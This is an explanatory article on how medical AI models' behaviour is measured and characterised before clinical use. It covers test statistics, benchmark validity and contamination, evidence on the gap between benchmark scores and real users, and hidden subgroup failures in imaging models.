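# What counts as an adequate description of a medical AI model's behaviour before clinical use, and who decides

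## Medical AI and what it means to describe its behaviour

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that has learned from data to do some part of clinical work, such as reading a scan or estimating a patient's risk. Its developers adjust a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, rather than writing out the rules it follows, so they have to test it to find out how it behaves. Before a hospital lets such software influence care, someone has to judge whether people know enough about its behaviour. What evidence that judgement requires and who should make it are both unsettled.

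Medical AI software comes in several kinds. An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, for example by marking chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung. A risk score turns entries in a patient's record, such as age, pulse and blood results, into a probability, for instance the chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next few hours. Both are narrow tools that take inputs in a fixed form and return a label or a number. An assistant built on a large language model (a model trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) accepts free writing or speech and returns prose, such as a draft note of a consultation.

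Each product has an intended use, which is the maker's statement of what it does, which patients it is for, who should use it and in what setting. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from IMDRF, a forum of national medical device regulators, also lists contraindications and the place of the output in the clinical workflow as elements of this statement. The intended use can be very narrow. In *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, Ngwu (2026) gives the example of software that detects signs of a weak heart muscle in an electrocardiogram. Its output is only a prompt for an ultrasound scan, and no doctor should diagnose heart failure or start treatment based on that output alone.

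### The basic measures, on a fictional chest X-ray tool

Developers divide their examples into training data, from which the model learns, and test data, which they hold back to see how it does on other patients. This division is easy to spoil. McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, warn against testing a sepsis model on records that already include antibiotics, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects infection. Yang (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, extends the point to risk scores in general. A score may be accurate because it relies on signs of clinicians' own suspicions, and results from after those suspicions arise do not describe how it performs before anyone has noticed a change.

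Take a fictional tool that flags one serious finding on chest X-rays. Among the patients for whom its maker intends it, 5% have the finding. The maker tests it on 1,000 of them, none from the training data, and a panel of radiologists decides which films truly show the finding. The counts are these:

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the film | 45 | 95 | 140 |
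| Tool clears the film | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. The tool wrongly flags the other 95. As a result, only 45 of the 140 flagged patients, about 32%, have the finding, because patients without it outnumber those with it by nineteen to one. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The tool gets 900 of the 1,000 films right, while a program that cleared every film would get 950 right and miss every case. McKinney and colleagues illustrate this problem with the same 5% prevalence.

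The share of flags that are correct also varies with the setting. If sensitivity and specificity were both 90% in each setting, about 69% of flags would be correct in an emergency department where 20% of patients have the finding, compared with 8% in a screening clinic where 1% have it. Ngwu therefore warns that a threshold acceptable among patients referred to specialists may overwhelm primary care with false alarms.

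The tool gives each film a score, and its maker chooses the threshold score at which a film is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so each threshold has its own sensitivity and specificity. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds gives a curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it is perfect. When users see only flags, however, McKinney and colleagues prioritise the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use.

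A model can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For example, about one in five patients given a 20% chance of sepsis should develop it. If every probability from a well-calibrated sepsis score were halved, the AUC would stay the same because the order of the patients would not change. But a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of 20% or more would no longer treat those whose real risk is between 20% and 40%.

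All such figures come from a sample, and another 1,000 patients would have given slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that, over many repeated studies, would produce ranges containing the true value about 95% of the time. For the X-ray tool's specificity, based on 950 patients, the interval runs from about 88% to 92% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). For sensitivity it runs from 79% to 96%, because only 50 patients in the test had the finding, so the rate of missed cases remains rather uncertain despite the size of the test.

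### Characterisation and adequacy

A characterisation describes how a model behaves, including its errors and uncertainty, across the conditions in which people will use it. The table of counts falls short of this. It gives the errors, and the confidence intervals add the uncertainty, but most of the conditions are missing, such as portable machines at the bedside or patients too ill to sit upright. In the draft of IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), regulators call it important that data cover the equipment and collection sites as well as the kinds of patient.

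Regulators also use "characterisation" in a broader sense. In 2025, IMDRF used it to mean a description of what medical software is, what it is for, and who should use it, how, where and when. This is close to a statement of intended use with a technical description attached. Testers need it to list the conditions to test, but a maker could write all of it before testing the software on any patients.

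Validating a product means showing that it meets a requirement, which is different from characterising it, even if both use the same data. The X-ray tool passes if its measured sensitivity must be at least 85% but fails if the whole confidence interval must lie above 85%, although the description of its behaviour is the same in both cases. The term "external validation" blurs this distinction because it usually refers to testing a model on patients from places or times not used to build it, whether or not anyone has set a pass mark. Such tests add a great deal to a characterisation. Health Education England, then a training body of the English health service, noted that many models do well on data from their developer's own source and significantly worse on data from elsewhere.

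An explanation is an account of why the tool produced an output. A maker may know that the tool misses one case in ten without knowing why, and a picture highlighting the patch of lung that led to one flag doesn't show how many flags are wrong. Monitoring means watching a product after release, and some behaviour appears only then. IMDRF's draft gives the example of clinicians coming to over-rely on a device, a risk that may develop over time and be missed in testing.

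A description is adequate when it is good enough to support a stated decision about a stated use, so a file of results cannot be called adequate without specifying the decision and the use. An adequate description can be unfavourable. For example, results that firmly establish that a tool misses half of all cases are an adequate basis for refusing to buy it.

Suppose a hospital has only the X-ray results. It could use the tool as a second reader, with a radiologist reading every film first and then rechecking any she had cleared that the tool flags. On these results, that would mean at most about 95 unnecessary rechecks per 1,000 patients. Patients whose finding the tool misses are no worse off than before, provided the radiologist reads as carefully as she did without it. The results may well be enough for the hospital to decide to start using the tool this way.

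If the tool works unsupervised and clears films that no human reads, 860 of every 1,000 patients go home on the basis of its output. Five of those 860 have the finding, though the confidence interval for sensitivity is compatible with anything from 2 to 11. A hospital would want a tighter estimate. It would also want to know who the missed patients are and what the tool does with a blurred film, neither of which the file covers. The figures in the file are the same as before, but the use has changed in ways that IMDRF's draft lists among the influences on whether measured performance is acceptable: the severity of the condition, the presence of other checks that can catch errors, and whether an intervention follows without clinical oversight.

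### The model, the deployed product and the human-AI team

The proviso about the radiologist's care concerns her behaviour as much as the tool's, which shows that "how the AI behaves" is ambiguous. The phrase can refer to the model, which IMDRF defines as a "mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction" from new data. It can also refer to the deployed product, which is the model together with its instructions, data sources, safeguards and interface. For the X-ray tool, the product includes the threshold, the link to the hospital's image archive and the coloured banner on the screen. Or the phrase can refer to the human-AI team, meaning the clinician or patient and the product, whose joint decisions affect care. The team's behaviour includes things the model's does not, such as a radiologist having learned to ignore the banner.

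In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found that three older language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

A thought experiment shows how far findings about one of these things hold for another. In it, three products use the same language model. A note-drafting tool records a consultation and writes a summary for the doctor to correct and sign. A triage chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. An autonomous prescriber reads the medical record, chooses a drug and sends the order to the pharmacy. Sharing a model like this is quite realistic. *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing from the US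 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its advisers, described how one general-purpose "foundation model" could underlie both a program that identifies tumour tissue and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report.

The products differ in how much they do without a human. On the scale proposed in *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025), the note-drafter counts as transforming information and the chatbot as supporting decisions. The prescriber exceeds the scale's highest level, at which a person still reviews the actions.

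Suppose testers find that the model, given a typed case, sometimes invents a medication, and that it confuses two drugs with similar names. The makers of all three products have reason to worry, but the error rates measured on the model don't carry over to their products. The prescriber's maker may have added a check against the pharmacy's list that blocks invented drugs, while the note-drafter's maker may have written instructions that happen to make invention more frequent.

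The rates that matter for patients have to come from tests of each product, and often of each team. The proportion of signed notes with a serious omission depends on the microphone and on how closely doctors read drafts at the end of a long clinic. The proportion of emergencies the chatbot sends to hospital depends on what frightened people type and leave out. Evidence about notes cannot show how often the prescriber overlooks an allergy, because drafting a note may never require looking one up.

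Good results are less likely than bad ones to carry over from one use of a model to another. If signed notes contain few errors, that is partly because doctors checked them, and no doctor checks the prescriber's decisions. Ye and colleagues make a compatible point about weaknesses, that each level of autonomy inherits the unsolved problems of the levels below and adds its own.

The FDA suggested an arrangement consistent with this division in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy. Regulators could receive a shared file on a foundation model, including information such as its training methods and known limitations (HLTH, *FDA Explores Regulatory Framework for Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). The file would not authorise any medical use of the model. The maker of each product would still have to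 demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

### Sampling, conversation and versions

Testers can sample the behaviour of the X-ray tool even though the number of possible X-ray images is astronomical. Sampling works because patients will arrive through much the same process next month, the tool answers one question about every film, and radiologists can settle whether the answer was right. A thousand films from this flow of patients can represent the rest, within the limits of the confidence interval.

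A model's behaviour in open conversation is much harder to describe. Users decide what to bring up, so nobody knows the mix of questions before release, and each reply affects what comes next. If a patient's message could take any of ten medically different forms at each of six turns, there would be a million possible conversations before counting differences in wording. Small differences in wording can also change the advice. Bean and colleagues describe two users who sent very similar messages about symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care. A correct answer to one message is therefore weak evidence that a similar message will get a correct answer.

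The FDA observed in 2024 that free text can bring combinations of inputs that developers never encountered, and that uncertainty about the limits of a device's output makes it hard to confirm the bounds of its intended use. In its 2026 paper, the agency doubts that extensive testing on a representative sample of inputs and outputs is practical for generative products (quoted in Eglovitch, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). It also concedes that evaluating every conceivable input may be unreasonable (reported in Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026).

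Testers can collect a thousand conversations and compute an error rate with an uncertainty interval, but the interval applies only to conversations that arise in the same way, from similar users with similar worries. Someone has to argue that real use will resemble the test conversations, and for a new chatbot that argument is at first a guess.

Test results apply only to the version of a product that was tested. Moving the X-ray tool's threshold changes its sensitivity and specificity, even though the model stays the same. Retraining the model on one hospital's own films, which IMDRF calls localisation, creates a version that the original test does not cover. Products built on language models are especially likely to change after testing, because an outside supplier may update the underlying model on its own schedule. The FDA is seeking comments on how makers should detect and evaluate such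 changes, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

McKinney and colleagues suggest that evaluators specify a locked version and run each case several times, since even a locked language model can give different outputs for the same input. IMDRF advises makers to revisit their characterisation when the software changes. A description can also go out of date when the software does not change. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machines, the tool's 90% sensitivity, measured on images from the old machines, may not hold for the new ones.

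## What benchmark results show

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. For products built on language models, benchmark scores are often the first evidence a buyer sees, and lately some of them have been very high. The step from a high score to readiness for clinical use usually goes unargued. Written out, it looks like this:

1. The test measures the ability it names.
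2. Clinical work needs that ability.
3. The conditions of the test match the conditions of use.
4. The model's answer settles what happens to the patient.
5. Therefore, a model with a high score is ready for clinical use.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow even if all four premises are true, because clinical work may need other abilities too. The argument works only if "needs that ability" means something closer to "needs that ability and little else".

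The argument is fairly sound for the X-ray tool. The test films resemble the films it will read, at least while the hospital keeps its current machines, and if no human reads the films it clears, its answer determines what happens next. Every premise is harder to defend for language models.

### The main kinds of benchmark and recent scores

The earliest medical benchmarks for language models reused examination questions. MedQA, the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination, each based on a vignette (a short description of a patient). *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years relied on public benchmarks built from exams. *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves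 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Darwin, a model from the medical AI company OpenEvidence, was the first to score 100% on MedQA.

Other benchmarks score free text. For each conversation in OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians have written a rubric that lists what a good reply should contain or avoid. Each item has a weight, which is negative for harmful content. The qualities scored include accuracy, completeness, communication and awareness of context, according to *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026). A later version, *HealthBench Professional*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work: questions about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. It has 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and its scoring adjusts for reply length.

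Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 43.7 for replies written by physicians, 48.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 59 for the product ChatGPT for Clinicians, on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100. LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* gives 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* gives 66.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These models therefore write better replies than physicians do, by criteria that physicians wrote. The implications for care are less clear, since a physician who answers a colleague in two sentences may lose points for leaving out things the colleague already knew.

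Task suites are designed for breadth. MedHELM covers 121 clinical tasks in decision support, note generation, patient communication, research and administration. McKinney and colleagues value this breadth but warn that an overall score hides differences between tasks, and that the separate tasks do not resemble a whole clinical workflow. PhysicianBench comes closer to a workflow by having a model act inside an electronic health record. It has 100 cases from 21 specialties, and *InclusionMed* describes 670 checkpoints, some of which a program verifies by inspecting the record's state.

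A few benchmarks use data from real patients. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenEvidence's product, at three levels in Chinese. A model's score is the share of rubric points it earns, and a reply with a safety-critical error earns none.

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
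|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question that names the guideline | 97.5–99.7% |
| Standardised cases | 852 | A stated question and only the facts needed to answer it | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real laboratory records | 365 | A full laboratory report, with the clinical problem unstated | 18.2–44.7% |

Models that recall guidelines almost perfectly miss more than half of the points when they have to identify the problem from a laboratory report. Some of the loss comes from the scoring, because many points required the model to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, but the prompts did not ask for one. No physicians took the test, so nobody knows what a good human score would be.

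### Saturation, contamination and automated grading

A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. On the guideline questions, the ten models answered between 311 and 318 of 319 correctly, and their confidence intervals overlapped. These results would not help a hospital choose between the models, although they differ considerably on other tests. Zhao and colleagues found, for example, that OpenEvidence's product ranked seventh on the standardised cases and first on the laboratory records. The remaining doubts about the models concern abilities that the guideline questions do not measure.

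A model's high score could come from memory if its training data included the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. McKinney and colleagues note that published benchmarks may enter training data and that developers often do not disclose what they trained on, so outsiders can rarely rule contamination out. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* raises this problem for a comparison in which general models beat specialised medical tools. It adds that OpenAI, whose GPT-5.2 was in the comparison, created HealthBench.

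Marking free-text replies by hand is slow and expensive, so another language model often does it. Zhao and colleagues compared their automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgements about whether a reply met a criterion. The grader matched the physicians' majority vote 94.5% of the time. Each physician, compared in a similar way with the other two, matched 92.3% of the time on average. Agreement was lowest, for both the grader and the physicians, on whether a reply had applied the evidence properly to the patient, which is arguably the most important judgement.

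This is good evidence for that grader, but it covers only one model's replies to the laboratory cases. A grader can also agree with physicians overall yet share some biases with the models it marks. One known bias is towards longer answers. When the researchers told two models to answer briefly, normally or in detail, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters. Correcting for length did not change the ranking on the laboratory cases.

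Jiang and colleagues caution that a grader's scores can correlate with expert marks without agreeing with them. A grader that scored every reply ten points higher than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined MedQA and HealthBench and concluded that exam questions often lack essential clinical context and that automated scores can vary with the choice of judge.

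### Whether a test measures the ability it names

No instrument measures diagnostic reasoning directly. Psychologists have long had the same problem with intelligence and depression, and they developed the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, medical and otherwise, from leading research conferences. In 78% of cases the makers had defined what they wanted to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

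The review also explains how questions borrowed from human exams can mislead. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle, so a good score on it does not predict performance on larger numbers. Writers of exam vignettes similarly leave out most of the information the candidate doesn't need. Alaa and colleagues found that real clinical notes mention many more medical concepts than MedQA vignettes do.

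Alaa and colleagues tried to measure the validity of MedQA directly, because a lack of evidence that a test is valid doesn't show that it is invalid. They matched each exam question with ten physicians' notes from a large academic medical centre in which the same diagnosis or drug appeared in the plan for the patient. Then they tested seven models on both. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the real cases. Llama 3 got 54% and 48%, which put it sixth on the exam and first on the real cases. Across all seven models, the correlation between the two scores was about zero. Even on cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4 was right only 29% of the time, compared with 28% overall.

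These proof-of-concept results come from models that are now old. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the notes, which lowers its score but doesn't show that it lacked the knowledge. Two patients with the same diagnosis in their notes may also present very different problems.

A larger study is kinder to exams. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, gave 71 models 1,100 exam-style questions and analysed the answers with item response theory, a standard method in educational testing. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is taken to be

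1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A model therefore gains more from answering hard, sharply separating questions than from answering easy ones.

The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting ranking with rankings from other benchmarks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was 0.55 for HealthBench, which means the two rankings agreed on roughly 77% of pairs, and 0.73 for MedHELM. It was −0.28 for a test of summarising clinical notes, which is compatible with no relation. Ranking the models by plain percentage correct gave almost the same figures.

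Exam questions therefore measure something that several other written tests also measure, but apparently not the skill of summarising notes, which is close to what the note-drafting tool needs. The numbers are imprecise because only eight models also had HealthBench scores and only six had MedHELM scores. Even a perfect correlation between two written tests would not establish that either one predicts how patients fare.

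Stress tests can also check what a score measures. The tester makes a change whose proper effect is known in advance. Rewording a question leaves the medicine unchanged, so the answer should stay the same. If the tester replaces the correct option with "none of the above", a model that has worked out the diagnosis can choose the new option, while a model that picks the most familiar option will choose a wrong diagnosis. Removing the image should make a question about an X-ray unanswerable, unless the text reveals the answer. A model that keeps answering such questions correctly must be using the wording, the options or memorised answers.

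In a simple test of this type, Alaa and colleagues found that every model's accuracy on MedQA fell as they added answer options. Part of that fall occurs because a guess is less likely to be right when there are more options, but a doctor with a real patient has no list of options. Luo and colleagues found another warning sign in some models, which did worse on the easiest questions than on slightly harder ones. OpenAI's codex-mini got 88.5% of the easiest group right and 98.1% of the next. Luo and colleagues suspect that such models respond to the surface format of a question, but do not claim to know the cause.

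### Whether clinical work needs that ability

Licensing exams test knowledge that a medical AI model needs, but a human candidate's score also indicates other clinical skills. Alaa and colleagues cite research on how licensing scores relate to later professional success. That research concerns people, who have also spent years learning to take a history and to notice when a patient looks ill. A language model with the same score may have none of these other skills.

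*MentalHospital* (2026) describes a simulated psychiatric clinic in which 12 models, 14 medical trainees and eight experts interviewed patients. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. In subjective ratings, however, the best models matched or beat the experts on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigour and appropriate treatment, but did worse at conducting the interview.

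Total scores can also hide which parts of the work a model does badly. Jiang and colleagues describe a test of 21 leading models on 29 standardised cases. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst early on, when they tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible. They also describe a test in which models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those that clinicians had marked as critical for safety. That test had just five scenarios, all deliberately difficult, but an unweighted total would have made the models look much safer than they were.

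### What happens with real users

An exam question gives the model a complete and orderly account of the patient, and only the model's answer is marked. Bean and colleagues tested what happens when members of the public have to describe the problem and then make the decision themselves.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the relevant conditions. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Each group produced 600 answers.

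When working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the models chose the right course of action in at most 44% of cases, no better than the control group. They were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, with the control group's odds of doing so 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts help to explain why. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that users began with only part of the necessary information in 16 of them, and supplied more later in seven of those. Across all conversations, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with 91% to 99% when tested without users. Users' final lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions. The models named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about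 a third of them correct, while users wrote down an average of 1.3, of which 39% were correct.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions, while its users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also tested simulated users, with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores on this measure showed no relation to real people's scores, so the simulations did not show which scenarios real people would find hard.

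The participants were not ill, and real patients may be more frightened or more motivated. Even so, the study is direct evidence against the assumptions that test conditions match real use and that the model's answer determines the outcome, at least for advice to the public.

### How much each assumption costs

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used this trial to estimate how much each unmet assumption contributes to the gap between benchmark and use. They write the gap as a sum,

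R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a,

where R_B is performance on the benchmark, R_D is performance in use and Γ_a is the part that comes from assumption a. They then drop the assumptions one after another.

| Situation | Success at naming a relevant condition | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets one complete prompt written by doctors | 95% | – |
| The model gets one message written by a patient | 83% | 12 |
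| The model and the patient exchange several messages | 64% | 19 |
| Real users give the final answer | 34% | 30 |

Patients' wording and the back-and-forth of conversation account for 31 points of the loss. Raman and colleagues attribute these points to "task assumptions", which a benchmark with patient-written, multi-turn conversations could remove. The other 30 points come from "outcome assumptions" about what people do with the answer. Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark can test these because the necessary data lie outside the conversation. As another example, they cite a trial in which health workers thought well of a model's help but did not get better at deciding which patients to test.

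Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the size of each step depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a patient's first message leaves out a symptom. If the model has to answer at once, the omission may make its answer wrong, but in a conversation a follow-up question can bring out the symptom. Conversation may therefore have quite a different effect with patients' messages than with the doctors' complete descriptions. Had the analysis introduced conversation first, it might have accounted for 5 points of the drop instead of 19, leaving 26 for patients' wording. The total would still be 31, since both orders start at 95% and end at 64%.

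The even split between task and outcome assumptions also depends on the order in which they are counted. In the last step, success fell from 64% to 34%, as if users kept about 53% of the correct answers. If users had received the model's answers to the clean prompts and kept the same proportion, success would have fallen from 95% to about 50%. Their decisions would then account for about 45 points of the gap, and wording and conversation for 16. The constant proportion is assumed for illustration, but the example shows that the share due to users' decisions is not fixed at about half. The last step is also larger because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and users wrote down fewer conditions than the model had mentioned.

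Raman and colleagues offer the figures as a rough guide to which assumptions most need testing, and the figures are adequate for that purpose. On either calculation, users' decisions greatly reduce performance.

The percentages are for GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ as the public used them in autumn 2024. The 2026 decomposition is based on the same trial, so neither is evidence about the models of late 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would do better. A model that asked better questions could well recover some of the 19 points lost in conversation, but another trial with people would be needed to find out whether they would then act on its advice.

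### What benchmarks are good for

A strong argument for benchmarks is that they are cheap and anyone can repeat them. Alaa and colleagues point out that few researchers can embed a model in a health system. Simulated consultations are also constructed tests, so their validity needs checking too. Being able to repeat a test cheaply matters even more for products whose underlying model keeps changing, since nobody will recruit another 1,298 people to test each update.

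Benchmarks are also good at exposing failures. A model that misses an emergency in a clear written description will probably also miss it when a frightened patient leaves out important facts. Breaking a score down by specialty can show where a model is weakest. On the standardised cases in the tests by Zhao and colleagues, nine of the ten models did worst in obstetrics and gynaecology, which a maternity hospital would want to know.

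A score can therefore justify rejecting a model, choosing which models to test further, or withholding an update that performs worse than the previous version. Even rejection requires some care, because a low score can result from how the answers were marked, as with the unrequested Chinese guidelines. A high score shows that the model can do the test tasks under the test conditions, but not how often it makes harmful errors when used with patients, or whether patients and clinicians do better with the product than without it.

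Raman and colleagues propose BenchmarkCards to show how a test differs from the use a model is being considered for. The makers of a benchmark fill in one half of the card once, with facts about their test. Anyone considering a particular use fills in the other half. Raman and colleagues' example card, for the test behind the 95% figure and a chatbot that advises patients, reads roughly as follows.

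| Question | The benchmark | Does this hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced physicians | No, patients write their own messages |
| Is the information complete? | Yes | Partly, as patients may omit or misreport things |
| Is there one message or several? | One | No, there are several |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What counts as success? | The model picks the right condition or action | No, the result depends on what the user does |

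The card is the start of a staged evaluation. The hospital or company first collects a sample of real conversations and checks how far the model's performance falls on them. It improves the model if necessary, then runs studies with people to test the most important assumptions about their behaviour. Raman and colleagues say a few samples are enough for the first stage, in reply to the objection that this evaluation costs too much. They also say few practitioners would know which differences between real patients and exam vignettes matter most, in reply to the objection that practitioners already know the two differ.

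Nobody has yet shown that the cards lead to better decisions, as their inventors acknowledge. A card can also reveal a mismatch without indicating how much harm the mismatch does. For the autonomous prescriber, for example, the answer to "Is the model's answer the final decision?" would be yes. That removes one reason to discount a benchmark score, but only because no doctor or patient is there to catch a mistake.

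## Testing in subpopulations

A good average can hide a very bad result in a small group of patients. Suppose the maker of the chest X-ray tool runs a larger test on 10,000 films, of which 5% show the finding. The tool flags 450 of the 500 positive films, so its sensitivity is still 90%. One group makes up 4% of the patients and has the finding as often as everyone else, so 20 of the 500 positive films come from that group. The tool could miss all 20 and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%, because it would have flagged 450 of the other 480, or about 94%.

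Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst case,

S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x,

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the group's share of the patients. (Strictly, x should be its share of the positive cases, which is the same thing only if the disease is equally common in every group.) They applied it to Lunit Insight CXR, a commercial chest X-ray product whose sensitivity averaged 84% in the studies they collected. Women made up 47% of the patients, so sensitivity among women could have been as low as 66%. For a group with a 14% share, the formula allows a sensitivity of zero once the overall figure falls to 86%. Nothing suggests that the product does this badly in any group, but the average doesn't rule it out.

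### Kinds of group

Demographic groups, such as women or people over 80, get most of the attention, but performance can also differ between clinical subtypes of one disease. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) re-examined a model that found 98.1% of hip fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is most likely to need help with.

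Technical groups differ in equipment, site or how staff take the image. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that one lung nodule detector approved in Japan had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners. Language groups matter mostly for products that read or write text.

Groups of these kinds overlap, which makes gaps between them hard to interpret. Chest X-rays taken from front to back, the usual method at the bedside, make the heart look larger than those taken from back to front. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart and measured a sensitivity of 46% on front-to-back films and 59% on back-to-front ones. If one ward's patients are older and too ill to stand, an apparent gap between age groups may come from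 how the films were taken. Bissoto and colleagues cite earlier findings that differences between the sexes on chest X-rays often come from associated factors such as tubes and lines. More training data from women would not necessarily close such a gap.

### Groups without a label

Testers can compare groups only if someone has recorded who belongs to them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for data that contain important subsets nobody has recognised or labelled. In their best-known example, which concerns pneumothorax (collapsed lung), a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model trained on a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax film in the test set by whether it showed a drain.

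The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure was high because 80% of the cases had a drain. But a patient with a drain is already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the model did worst on the patients it would be most useful for. A sepsis model has much the same problem if its inputs include antibiotic orders, because it does well on patients a doctor has already decided to treat.

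Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the subtypes in advance and label the test data for them, but they will miss any subtype they don't think of. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may miss a rare one. Or an algorithm can sort the films into clusters by how similarly the model represents them, and a person can examine the clusters with the most errors. On the pneumothorax films, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so the algorithm would have given a reviewer a strong hint. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, it barely separated the known subtypes.

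Bissoto and colleagues tried clustering on a larger scale, with 223,228 chest X-rays. Their model's sensitivity ranged from 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded facts such as sex, age, race and type of film, and from 10% to 98% across 15 groups that the clustering algorithm found.

Part of that wider range comes from the method. The algorithm sorted films partly by the model's own predictions, and a cluster of films that the model tends to call positive will have high sensitivity and low specificity whoever the patients are. The cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%. It was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other films. The clusters are more convincing as leads for experts to follow up. Pacemakers were characteristic of one of the worst clusters. Two others had support devices in common, but their sensitivity differed by 24 percentage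 points, and nothing in the recorded data explained the difference.

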